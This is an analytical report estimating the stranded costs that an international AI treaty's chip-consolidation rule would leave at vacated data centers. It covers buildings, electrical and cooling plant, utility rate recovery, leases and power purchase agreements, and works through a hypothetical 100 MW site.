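# Data-center buildings, power contracts and grid upgrades left behind when AI chips are removed

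## Which chips would be moved, and who pays for a data center's power supply

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that contain AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips need supporting equipment, including cooling systems, backup generators, a substation and a connection to the electricity grid. AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years. The building and electrical equipment can last for decades, and the owners, lenders and electric utilities that paid for them expect to recover their money slowly.

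Some proposed international agreements call for consolidation, which means that states agree to move AI chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. A monitored facility is a declared data center where inspectors can check which chips are present and how they are being used. A data center that has lost its AI chips is a vacated site, and a monitored facility that takes them in is a receiving site. The chips can be moved by truck, but the substation and the long-term power contract stay behind, and someone has to keep paying for them.

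### Why an agreement would gather chips together

The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model, and inspectors would check that nobody exceeds the cap.

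MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, argues that hardware is easier to check because its supply chain has bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Training a leading model also takes thousands of these chips. But current chips have weak built-in security, so Scher and colleagues think that inspectors need physical access to them, and inspectors can cover only a limited number of sites. Gathering the chips also makes it easier to confirm that a cluster is switched off, or to disable it if a state keeps breaking the agreement.

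*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a practical reason not to regulate data centers as such. There are hundreds or thousands of data centers above 5 megawatts (MW), some of them run classified government networks, and most hold no AI chips. The paper cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that put more than 80% of data-center power use outside AI. AI's share has grown since then, but an ordinary data center full of web servers would still have no AI chips to hand over.

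The need to gather chips might also lapse. Scher and colleagues suggest that developing security features good enough to monitor chips wherever they are could take two to five years, plus some time to build or retrofit the chips. The agreement might last for decades. So a vacated site could stand empty for a few years or for good, which makes it harder for a utility to decide whether to keep a substation ready.

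### The consolidation clause

Article V of the draft covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips count as one set if they sit in the same place, work together over a network, or share a sufficiently fast connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find these clusters, list them and move them into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency. That is short compared with the notice periods common in large electricity contracts. States would also try to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers in the declared facilities. Any later transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the agency's approval.

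The agency can also require states to consolidate their chips further, which matters a good deal to anyone who lends against a data center. States may not spread their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible, but this clause of the draft sets no fixed number of permitted sites. A data center could therefore qualify as a monitored facility on day 120 and lose its chips in a later round, although the United States and China could each veto the agency's decision.

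According to the commentary, Scher and colleagues would let a large data center and its chips stay where they are, in private hands, as long as inspectors can monitor them, although the clause alone seems to require emptying almost every AI data center in the world. The same allowance appears in notes to a closely related treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger. In both, mainly the smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, and their owners would then use them remotely.

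An appendix to the MIRI draft gives figures for "large" and "smaller" in H100-equivalents. Utilities and their regulators use megawatts, so the figures need converting. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, publishes both computing capacity and power for the largest sites. The five largest of these sites by power hold about 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, which is the power the computers themselves draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, at 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power by default. These ratios give the middle column below. Older chips would need more power for the same number of H100-equivalents.

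| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate facility power | Treatment in the MIRI draft's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Less than 1–2 MW | Chips must move |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | From 1–2 MW up to 10–18 MW | Left open |
| Over 10,000 | More than 10–18 MW | Chips may stay if the site can be secured and monitored; otherwise they move |

Suppose a data center with 100 MW of total facility power loses its chips five years into service. By the same ratios, it would have held roughly 56,000 to 103,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts operations in 8-bit arithmetic and the MIRI draft in 16-bit, but the two counts agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs 8-bit work twice as fast. Even with chips a third as efficient, the site would be well above the 10,000 threshold, so under the draft as its authors explain it, the site would probably keep its chips.

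### Three cases

How much gets left behind depends on which version of the rule the states adopt, and the range is very wide.

With *monitoring in place*, large sites stay as they are and only the small clusters move. A cluster of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents draws less than about 2 MW. *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a Berkeley Lab researcher's briefing for Montana legislators, reports that special electricity tariffs for data centers have minimum sizes ranging from 2 MW at one utility to 500 MW at another. Most of the small clusters fall below even the lowest minimum. Moving them would inconvenience their owners, who would lose the use of a server room, but would barely affect utilities. The hypothetical site would have to pay for inspection equipment and tighter security, and would continue to buy power.

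*Partial consolidation* adds the sites in the open middle band, any large site that inspectors cannot secure, and any site the technical agency later orders closed. Most of the emptied sites would be a few megawatts in size, but occasionally one would be large, and the 100 MW site could be one of the large ones.

Under *removal from most sites*, states would keep chips only at a small number of very large campuses, and the capacity of those campuses would become the constraint. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated in early December that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If states moved the rest into those 99 sites, the sites would have to absorb about 1.2 times as much computing as they already hold, or between 0.3 and 2.3 times across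 that interval. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may take longer if receiving sites have to build new capacity first.

Nobody can say how many sites the strictest rule would empty, because the database has many gaps below 100 MW and its coverage outside the United States is still growing. The half of the world's computing that it misses is an unknown mix of small sites and large foreign ones. It seems clear, though, that the hypothetical site would be vacated only under partial consolidation or removal from most sites. A negotiator who settles on monitoring chips in place avoids nearly all of the cost of vacating it.

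### The parties around a site

The *operator* runs the data center and usually holds the contract for its electricity. Another company may own the chips, and a third may use them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and other large cloud companies, and the terms for any one site are often secret. The operator may own the building or lease it from a *landlord*, who has borrowed against the expected rent.

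A *generator* owns the plant that produces the power, such as a gas plant or a wind farm. The data center's operator or a utility may have signed a power purchase agreement with the generator, which is a long-term contract to buy its output, or to settle against the market price, on agreed terms. The *utility* delivers the electricity over its wires and in many places owns power plants too. A *grid operator* balances supply and demand across the high-voltage network, often for many utilities, and plans the network's expansion. One example is PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest wholesale electricity market in the United States. The *regulator*, typically a state utility commission, approves what the utility may charge. The *other customers* are the households and businesses on the same system. They and the data center are all ratepayers, meaning customers who pay the utility's regulated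 charges.

Consolidation would affect these parties very unequally. The chips' owner would keep them and could go on using them remotely. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A company of that size may well own both a vacated site and a receiving one, so its gain at one would partly offset its loss at the other. A landlord with a single building would have no such offset, and neither would a local utility, unless the chips moved to another site it serves.

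The MIRI draft's ideas about compensation also focus on the chips. Governments could buy them outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring them in. Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Paying a company fairly for its chips would not compensate the utility that built a substation to run them.

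### How a utility gets its money back

A regulated utility is a monopoly, so a regulator sets its prices. The regulator first works out how much money the utility needs in a year, a sum called the revenue requirement:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

The rate base is the undepreciated utility investment on which a regulator allows a return. Depreciation returns part of the invested money each year, and the allowed return pays investors on the rest. As Cappers explains, the utility may recover only costs that it incurred prudently, and may earn a return only on equipment that is "used and useful" in serving customers. A substation beside an empty building could fail the "used and useful" test.

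Next the regulator divides the total among classes of customers, such as residential, commercial and large industrial. It sorts the costs by function (generation, transmission, distribution), identifies what drives each cost, and divides that cost among the classes according to their shares of the driver. Finally it designs the rates that customers in each class pay to cover the class's share.

An example with assumed numbers shows what happens when a large customer leaves a utility. The utility has annual operating costs of $180 million, excluding fuel, plus $40 million in depreciation and $10 million in taxes. It is also allowed a 7% return on its $1 billion rate base, or $70 million, which brings its revenue requirement to $300 million. One data center pays $30 million of that, and other customers pay $270 million. When the data center closes, the utility saves $5 million in operating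 costs but must still recover the cost of its past investments, so it needs $295 million from the remaining customers. If they cover the whole $25 million gap, their charges rise by about 9%. If shareholders cover it, they lose more than a third of their return. If the data center's contract requires it to cover the gap, neither group has to lose anything while those payments last.

According to Cappers, a developer can add a data center in two to three years, but the grid equipment to serve it can take three to eleven, so utilities typically have to start building and borrowing before the customer pays anything. He also asks who should pay if a data center closes early or goes bankrupt, but doesn't answer. Until recently, the utility's other customers would mostly have paid, according to *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3 that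 the data-center developer CloudHQ funded.

The same study models a 100 MW data center in Virginia that pays under Dominion Energy's new tariff for large customers. In the base case, the site brings in $836 million over the life of the assets, in present value, against $799 million in costs. That leaves a surplus of $37 million, less than 5% of revenue. Under other assumptions about the power supply, the result ranges from a surplus of $166 million to a deficit of $92 million. These figures assume that the customer stays. If it leaves in year five, the utility can stop buying energy for it on the market, but the new power plants and lines will already have been built, and without contractual protection the surplus would not last long.

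### Sunk cost and stranded cost

The difference between sunk and stranded costs matters financially here, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A stranded cost is the part of an investment or commitment that can no longer be recovered from its intended use or from the next best one.

Suppose a utility spends $40 million on a substation for a data center and depreciates it evenly over 40 years (assumed figures again). The full $40 million is sunk on the day the substation opens, but it isn't stranded while the customer is paying for it. After five years, the chips are removed with $35 million still in the rate base. If a factory moves in and its payments cover $20 million of that balance, the stranded cost is $15 million. Asking the regulator for $40 million, or even $35 million, would overstate the utility's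 loss.

A cost can also be stranded without being sunk. An operator with ten years left on a power purchase agreement still owes payments it has not yet made. If it can resell the power only for less than it pays, the difference is stranded. A penalty for leaving early changes who bears the stranded cost but not its size.

No government has yet removed chips from data centers under an agreement of this kind, and MIRI does not expect states to go straight to its draft. Evidence on the cost therefore has to come from existing contracts, models, and comparable events such as the closure of other large computing sites. No published study appears to have priced the sites that a treaty would vacate, but two come fairly close. Bertolacini and colleagues test a worst case in which the 100 MW data center never arrives. This differs from a departure in year five, when the utility has already collected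 five years of payments and written off part of its equipment. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, from June 2026, estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. Multiplying that figure by the number of years a vacated site stands empty would be wrong, because much of the loss is presumably income from computing, which consolidated chips could go on earning at the receiving site.

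Both studies also model one data center at a time. A treaty might empty dozens within a few months, and their owners would be looking for new tenants and power buyers at the same time. That would probably raise the stranded cost per site above any single-site estimate.

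## Listing and costing the buildings, electrical plant and liquid cooling

About two thirds of an AI data center's capital cost goes to the chips and the equipment removed with them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a new AI data center in the United States costs $4.5 million per server rack. The rack itself, which holds 72 Nvidia chips, accounts for $3 million, or 67%. Epoch AI gives almost the same split, with $26 billion of every $38 billion going to servers and networks. Analysts at the broker Bernstein put the chips alone at 39% of the total and all computing hardware at about 58%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), a news report from Investing.com.

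An agreement would cover only the AI chips, but they come built into racks with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The simplest assumption is that owners ship whole racks, along with the network equipment that connects them. Epoch AI estimates that everything left behind cost about $12 million per MW of IT power. If the hypothetical 100 MW site has 80 MW of IT power, which fits Epoch AI's ratios, it would have cost about $3 billion to build, and what stays would account for a little under $1 billion of that.

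### What stays on the site

Carpinelli and colleagues also price the rest of the data center per rack. Assuming that a rack and its share of the network equipment draw 125 kW, eight racks make up a megawatt, and the per-rack prices convert to the costs below. The useful lives and the $40 million substation cost for the site are also assumptions.

| Item | Cost ($ million per MW of IT power) | Useful life (assumed) | Can the owner move or resell it? |
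|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1.0 | No limit | Can be sold, at a price that depends on the grid connection |
| Shell | 1.9 | 40 years | Stays; goes to whoever buys the land |
| Electrical plant: transformers, switchgear, backup power | 4.2 | 20 years on average | Generators and smaller transformers move fairly easily; cabling does not |
| Cooling plant | 3.0 | 15 years on average | Chillers, pumps and cooling towers can move, at a cost; pipework stays |
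| Fiber, water rights and everything else | 1.9 | 20 years on average | Buried fiber stays; some water rights can be sold |
| Substation, if the utility owns it | 0.5 | 40 years | The utility may use it for other customers |

The first five lines add up to $12 million, which matches Epoch AI's figure, although that figure also includes utility works. To avoid counting the substation's cost twice, the example assumes that the utility owns it and that the electrical line covers only equipment on the operator's side of the meter.

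Other published totals vary a lot. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultants Turner & Townsend, gives $9.5 million per MW in Charlotte and $13.3 million in Silicon Valley for air-cooled data centers, and adds 7% to 10% for liquid cooling. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million for the United States and Canada from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. The firm's mid-range figure is $7.1 million for mainland China and $16 million for Japan, according to TechNode Global. These figures are not specific to AI data centers, but the buildings and equipment left behind at a Chinese site would probably have cost less per megawatt than those at an American one, which could matter when the two governments discuss compensation.

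Cost labels can also mislead. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per MW for "shell and core." At that price, the term must include the power and cooling plant, so an analyst who read it as the bare building would overstate the shell's cost about sixfold.

The cooling cost is the least certain. Turner & Townsend put mechanical equipment at 33% of construction cost in a liquid-cooled building, or about $3.5 million per MW in a city like Phoenix. Bernstein's estimate, 4% of $35 billion per gigawatt, is only $1.4 million per MW. Part of the gap may be because the two sources differ on what counts as cooling equipment and what counts as part of the building.

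Bernstein also breaks down the cost of the electrical plant. Generators and turbines take about 6% of total spending ($2.1 million per MW), transformers 5% ($1.75 million per MW), and uninterruptible power supplies 4% ($1.4 million per MW). An uninterruptible power supply is a bank of batteries and converters that carries the load for the few minutes before the backup generators start. The three amounts add up to more than the table's electrical line because Bernstein's total for physical infrastructure is higher, and because some of the turbines may supply a site's main power.

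A used generator or transformer would sell quickly at present. CRE Daily reports waits of 60 to 100 weeks for new generators, 68 to 113 weeks for transformers that stand on concrete pads outside a building, and 38 to 63 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, which routes power and cuts it off during a fault. Switchgear prices rose 60% between December 2021 and early 2026. Newer sites may also be easier to take apart. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes electrical and mechanical rooms that arrive already wired, and sometimes whole data halls delivered by truck.

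But those waits exist largely because companies are building so many data centers. An agreement strict enough to empty the 100 MW site would presumably also reduce the number of new AI sites, just as dozens of owners were trying to sell the same equipment. The best customers might be the receiving sites, if they have to expand. Anyone buying a diesel generator would also need a new air-quality permit, since these permits are generally issued for a specific location.

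Land, fiber and water need valuing site by site. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) finds that the prices of land with and without power are diverging sharply, so a parcel that loses its grid connection may lose much of its value. Fiber costs depend on the distance to the nearest network. In many western US states, the owner can sell a water right separately from the land, but the right may lapse if it goes unused for several years, so the owner has reason to deal with it early.

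### How liquid cooling works

An ordinary data center blows cool air through its racks. Current AI racks give off too much heat for air alone, so liquid has to carry most of it away.

The liquid picks up heat at the *cold plate*, a metal block that sits directly on the chip and has fine channels inside. Coolant, usually treated water or a mixture of water and glycol, flows through the channels. Pipes in the rack, called manifolds, deliver the coolant to each server and collect it again. The flow it takes follows from a simple equation:

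Heat removed per second = mass of coolant per second × specific heat × temperature rise

Water has a specific heat of about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If it warms by 10 degrees on its way through the rack, removing 100 kW takes about 2.4 liters a second.

The warm coolant then goes to a *coolant distribution unit*, a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, coolant from the racks flows along one side of thin metal plates and water from the building flows along the other, so heat crosses but the liquids never mix. They are kept separate because the channels in a cold plate clog easily, so the coolant must be much cleaner than the building's water.

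That second stream of water belongs to the *facility water loop*, a network of large pipes and pumps that carries the heat outdoors, where *heat rejection* equipment releases it. Cooling towers evaporate some of the water, and dry coolers blow outside air over coils. Chillers use refrigeration, which takes more electricity but works when the outside air is too warm for the other methods. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated their combined capacity at about 210 MW, roughly twice what the hypothetical site would need. Fans still cool the server parts that have no cold plate.

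The closer a part is to the chip, the more likely it is to fit only one generation of racks. Cold plates fit a particular circuit board and are removed with it. Hoses and manifolds have to match the rack's connectors. A coolant distribution unit can serve the next generation if its flow, pressure and temperature suit the new racks. The facility loop and cooling towers can take heat from almost any computer and from much industrial equipment.

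Electrical plant follows the same pattern. Transformers, medium-voltage switchgear and backup generators are general equipment, but the distribution gear next to the racks is specialized. Bernstein expects a shift to 800-volt designs by 2027 that could make much of that gear obsolete. Liquid cooling is becoming common. Facilities Dive reports that JLL predicts 80% of new facilities will have it and the average rack will draw 45 kW. A hall built for 125 kW racks would have spare cooling capacity for tenants with 45 kW racks, although they might need more air cooling than the hall provides.

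### Keeping idle plant in working order

Idle plant deteriorates. Still water corrodes pipes and breeds bacteria, diesel fuel degrades, and batteries fail if left uncharged. An owner who hopes to reuse the site has to circulate or drain the water, start the generators regularly, and keep the building dry and above freezing.

Most published costs are for operating sites. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) gives US figures for a 30 MW site, excluding electricity: about $2 million a year for maintenance, $1.3 million for security and $1.3 million for property tax. Emptying the racks saves little of this. KPMG finds that maintenance costs depend on the number of chillers, generators and power supplies, rather than on how much power the computers draw, and that security costs depend on the number of guard posts. One KPMG interviewee said that 60% of a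 typical maintenance budget goes to prevention and 40% to repairs, and idle machines should at least need fewer repairs.

For the hypothetical site, we assume that maintenance and property tax grow in proportion to its 80 MW of IT power and that security costs stay fixed. Engineering staff cost up to $1.4 million at a 30 MW site, and another of KPMG's interviewees thought the same workforce could look after 80 MW. With an assumed $0.5 million for insurance, the total is about $12 million a year, or about $10 million if repairs stop entirely. KPMG's benchmark is for conventional cloud data centers, so a liquid-cooled site might cost more.

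The owner has to pay the part of this sum that covers property tax, insurance and guards for as long as it holds the site, but could save roughly $4.6 million a year, or about $9 million over two years, by not maintaining the plant. Assuming neglect would cut the sale price by $100 million, maintenance is worth it if the chance of finding a buyer who would pay that difference is better than about one in eleven. The case for maintenance is weaker if the site may stand empty indefinitely, and stronger if chips might return once remote monitoring is good enough.

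### Calculating the stranded cost

The formula has four terms:

Stranded cost = unrecovered investment + unavoidable future payments − avoided costs − value in the next best use

*Unrecovered investment* is what the owner spent minus the amount already recovered, which is usually estimated from depreciation. *Unavoidable future payments* are those the owner must still make after the chips are removed, such as property tax. *Avoided costs* are savings on those payments, such as repairs that idle machines no longer need. They exclude the cost of running the computers, because the income that would have covered it is also lost. *Value in the next best use* is what the owner could get for the site or its parts, minus the cost of selling or moving them.

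The table below covers the buildings and plant of the 100 MW site and depreciates each item evenly over its assumed life. The last column assumes the least favorable kind of sale, in which the owner breaks up the site. The owner then recovers the full cost of the land, 30% of the remaining value of the electrical plant, 15% of the remaining value of the cooling plant, and nothing for the rest.

| | Cost when built ($ million) | Left after five years ($ million) | Proceeds of a break-up sale ($ million) |
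|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Shell | 155 | 136 | 0 |
| Electrical plant | 340 | 255 | 77 |
| Cooling plant | 245 | 163 | 24 |
| Fiber, water rights and other | 155 | 116 | 0 |
| Total | 970 | 745 | 176 |

Suppose the sale takes two years. Carnegie Endowment estimates that large technology companies' cost of capital is about 6% a year after inflation. At that rate, $176 million received in two years is worth $157 million today. Future payments are $12 million a year, or $24 million over the two years, and the owner avoids $4 million of that in repairs.

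$745 million + $24 million − $4 million − $157 million = $608 million

The final term matters most. If someone bought the whole site in working order after two years for 70% of its undepreciated value (also assumed), the stranded cost would fall to about $300 million. The actual price would depend on who the buyer is and whether the site keeps its grid connection.

The assumed useful lives are debatable, but they affect the estimate less. Epoch AI multiplies a facility's cost by 0.13 to get an annual charge, which implies a life of about 12 to 15 years at discount rates of 8% to 10%. If everything except the land lasted 15 years, the unrecovered investment would be about $670 million instead of $745 million.

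Depreciation shows how much of a building's cost the accounts have not yet written off, which may be very different from how much the owner has not yet earned back. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies were charging at least $6.6 million a year for a rack in October 2025, and concluded that an AI data center could pay for itself in about one year. An operator that rented out its chips at those prices for five years could have earned back the building's cost several times over. A government might reasonably consider this when deciding on compensation, though the operator could reply that it took the risk and still owns valuable property. A landlord that had collected only ordinary rent would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

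### Obsolescence that was coming anyway

The cost of removing the chips should include only the losses that removal causes, so the site should be compared with the same site had it kept its chips. That site would not have kept all of its plant for 20 years. Carnegie Endowment assumes that operators replace their chips every four years. On that schedule, the site would have been due for new racks in year eight, and its owner might well have had to replace some of the power distribution to run them.

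Suppose that $100 million of the electrical plant fits only the present racks. After five years, $75 million of that remains on the books, all of it included in the $608 million. The owner would have scrapped this equipment in year eight anyway, with $60 million still on the books. Removing the chips therefore cost the owner three years of use, worth $15 million in depreciation. Subtracting the other $60 million lowers the site's stranded cost to about $550 million.

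An owner seeking compensation has an incentive to leave this correction out. A negotiator could ask for the owner's replacement plans and depreciation schedules from before the agreement, when the owner had no reason to exaggerate how long the equipment would last. The correction can also be too large, because a new rack design does not make a transformer obsolete, and an operator that could have spread its refit over several years still loses something if it must write everything off at once.

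### Owned and leased buildings

In many cases the operator doesn't own everything, as assumed so far, but rents the building from a landlord who has also paid for the power and cooling plant. JLL reports that tenants typically pay for the technical fit-out, which for AI can cost as much as $25 million per MW. The landlord's part in KPMG's benchmark excludes the substation, the fiber connection and the fit-out of the floor where the racks stand. So the equipment nearest the racks, which is also the hardest to reuse, often belongs to the tenant.

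A lease changes who bears the loss on the rest. A landlord would have to charge about $126 million a year to recover $970 million with a return, using Epoch AI's factor of 0.13. If the operator signed a 15-year lease that it can't end early and removes its chips after five years, it owes that rent for another ten. The landlord loses nothing as long as the operator pays, and the operator can reduce its loss by subletting.

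Now suppose the lease lets the operator leave by paying two years' rent, or about $250 million. The landlord gets the building back and bears the remaining $360 million or so of the original $608 million. If a clause excuses the tenant from paying anything when a government orders the chips out, or if the tenant goes bankrupt, the landlord could bear nearly all of the $608 million. A negotiator who wants to know which companies an agreement would hurt has to read the termination clauses, because the size of the site is a poor guide to who bears the loss.

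The loss can also reach the landlord's lenders. The consultancy BCG describes a $38 billion debt sale, led by JP Morgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ, for two data centers tied to Oracle. Lenders on that scale may have security over the building or a guarantee from the tenant, so anyone estimating the loss should check for both before assigning any of it to them.

Leases can also lead to double counting, because the landlord recovers its investment through the rent. The total loss for the site should include either the landlord's unrecovered investment or the remaining rent. Discounted at 6%, ten more years of rent are worth about $930 million today. An analyst who added this to the landlord's $745 million of unrecovered investment would report a loss of almost $1.7 billion on buildings and plant that cost $970 million new. Payments between the landlord and tenant should affect only how the total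 is divided between them.

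## Ending or reselling the power purchase agreements

Besides an empty building, the operator of the 100 MW site has a contract for electricity it no longer needs. Suppose it signed a 15-year power purchase agreement (PPA) when the site opened, for 700,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year at $60 each. That is about what the site would use if it ran at 80% of full power on average. With ten years left, the operator is committed to paying $42 million a year. But it can resell the electricity, so it loses only the difference between the contract price and the resale price.

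### What the buyer still owes

Under a *physical* PPA, the generator delivers power to a named point on the grid, where the buyer takes ownership. After the computers are removed, the buyer still owes the contract price for everything the generator delivers and has to find someone else to take the power. In many US states, only the local utility may sell power to a customer, so the utility signs the PPA and passes the cost on to the data-center operator, who then owes the utility instead of the generator.

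Under a *financial* PPA, the generator sells its output on the wholesale market, and the data center buys power from its usual supplier. One party pays the other the difference between the contract price and the market price at an agreed location. If the contract price is $60 per MWh and the market price is $45, the buyer pays the generator $15 per MWh. If the market price is $70, the generator pays the buyer $10 per MWh. These payments don't depend on whether the buyer uses any electricity, so removing the chips doesn't change them.

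While the site was running, a high market price raised the operator's electricity bill but also brought in money from the power purchase agreement (PPA), and the two roughly canceled out. Once the site is empty, the operator still has the contract but no longer has the bill, so for ten years it makes money when power prices are high and loses money when they are low.

The third form is a power plant on or beside the site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, calls a customer connected on the plant's side of its grid connection a "co-located load" (FERC, 2025). The buyer typically owes a fixed payment for the plant plus the cost of fuel. When the computers shut down, the fuel cost stops but the fixed payment continues. A co-located plant can sell its output over the grid if its connection is large enough. A plant with no grid connection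 has no other customer until someone builds a line or moves the generators.

A government order to remove chips would probably not excuse most operators from paying for power under their PPAs unless the contracts dealt with changes in law. PPAs usually suspend obligations during events beyond a party's control, but such an order does not stop anyone from delivering or paying for electricity. The Edison Electric Institute's master agreement, a common American template, also does not count a buyer's inability to use or resell the power economically as such an event.

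### Calculating the loss or gain

The calculation for physical and financial PPAs is the same:

Yearly loss or gain = (contract price − market price) × contracted volume

A positive result is a loss. At the 6% discount rate used for the building, ten yearly payments are worth 7.36 times one payment today. The table assumes both prices keep pace with inflation.

| Market price per MWh (assumed) | Calculation | Each year | Ten years, discounted |
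|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | ($60 − $45) × 700,000 | $10.5 million loss | $77 million loss |
| $70 | ($60 − $70) × 700,000 | $7 million gain | $52 million gain |

At $70, the contract is an asset, so an operator would lose money by paying to cancel it. The ten remaining payments of $42 million have a discounted value of $309 million. Recording that figure as the stranded cost would overstate the loss fourfold in the first case and report a liability instead of an asset in the second.

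The market price in the formula should cover everything the contract delivers, which may include capacity. Capacity is a plant's commitment to be available in a future year, and the grid operator PJM pays for it separately. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a price of $325 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2028, up from $28.92 four years earlier. If the site's PPA included 100 MW of accredited capacity (the amount PJM credits after allowing for outages), that capacity would be worth $11.9 million a year at the newer price and $1.1 million at the older one. At the newer price, including it would turn the yearly loss in the table's first row into a gain of $1.4 million. Wind and solar farms receive much less capacity credit per megawatt, so capacity would add less to the value of their contracts.

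### Four ways out

The operator can keep the contract and *resell* the power into the wholesale market. This normally requires no agreement from the generator, but the operator needs a trader and carries the risk of price changes for ten years. The operator may also get less than the average market price. Solar farms, for example, produce most of their power in the middle of the day, when their combined output pushes prices down.

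*Assignment* transfers the contract to another buyer, who then bears the price risk. The generator and its lenders usually have to consent, and they will want either a buyer whose credit is as good as the operator's or a guarantee from the operator in case the new buyer fails to pay. If the contract price is $60 and the market price is $45, the operator would have to pay the new buyer about $77 million to take over the contract. If the market price is $70, the operator could charge the new buyer up to $52 million.

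A *termination payment* ends the contract. The discounted gap is again the natural starting point for setting the amount, because the generator can sell the same power at the market price. The two sides then argue about what that price will be over ten years. If the market price were $70, the generator would release the operator for nothing because it could sell the power for more. An operator that wants to leave therefore has reason to check first whether it is owed money. Under some contracts, a buyer that defaults receives nothing, even when the contract is worth something to it.

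The operator's bargaining position also depends on who is liable for the payments. If the buyer is a company that owns only one data center and has no guarantee from its parent, it can threaten bankruptcy, and the generator may settle for less than $77 million. The generator has little reason to accept less if Amazon or Google guaranteed the payments.

The fourth option is to *move the supply* to the receiving site, where the chips need power again. This costs nothing extra when the wholesale price is the same at both sites. The operator sells the old power at $45, buys the same amount for the receiving site at $45 and pays the $15 difference on its contract, so its total cost is still $60. Consolidation may therefore barely change power costs for an operator whose chips keep running.

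This arrangement fails when transmission lines are congested. Once a line is full, power becomes cheap on one side and expensive on the other. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), a study of the Texas market, notes that new power plants built elsewhere can serve a data center only up to the capacity of the corridor between them. If the receiving site's price were $10 higher, the operator would pay an extra $7 million a year, or $52 million over ten years. The new demand at the receiving site could widen the price gap.

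PJM limits how much outside capacity each zone can count. When it reran its latest auction without the price cap, capacity cost $777 per megawatt-day in the Chicago area and $555 elsewhere. PJM reports that delays to transmission upgrades significantly affected the import limits for Dominion's zone in Virginia, one of the places with the most data centers. So a contract with a plant in western Ohio might be worth little to a receiving site in Chicago or Virginia.

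An operator that moves its chips cannot always use a physical power contract at the new site. The Texas grid has only small links to neighboring grids, and a generator in Ohio cannot supply a site on another continent. The new site may also be in a state where only the local utility may sell power. In these cases the operator has to resell the old contract and buy power for the new site separately.

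### Plants built for one customer

A second buyer is harder to find when the contract price follows the cost of a particular plant. In October 2026, American Electric Power (AEP), a large Ohio-based utility group, signed an agreement with Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy for a 960 MW nuclear plant in Indiana. If the project goes ahead, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running the plant (Walton, 2026, *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*).

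If the plant's power cost $100 per MWh and the market price were $70 (both assumed), Amazon would lose about $24 million a year reselling a 100 MW share that ran 90% of the time. The contract would protect AEP and its other customers for as long as Amazon paid, but Amazon would be left with an expensive contract. No plant is operating at present. If a treaty took effect before construction, the companies could cancel with most of the money unspent, so a negotiator should record how far each project has progressed as well as the size of its contract.

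The best-known case of on-site gas turbines is xAI's first data center in Memphis. In July 2025, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines there with a combined capacity of 247 MW. As issued, the permit expires in January 2027. The turbines could run elsewhere, but the permit does not transfer to another site.

If the hypothetical site had rented turbines instead of signing a PPA, it might owe a fixed $20 million a year (assumed) for the remaining ten years, a present value of $147 million. If another customer took over the rental after one year, the cost would fall to about $20 million plus the expense of moving the machines. A quick transfer looks likely in the current market. AEP has secured 13 gigawatts (GW) of turbines, and AEP's Bill Fehrman calls them "a scarce resource" that will gain value (Howland, 2026, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*). But as with used transformers,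 turbines might no longer be scarce if an agreement emptied many sites.

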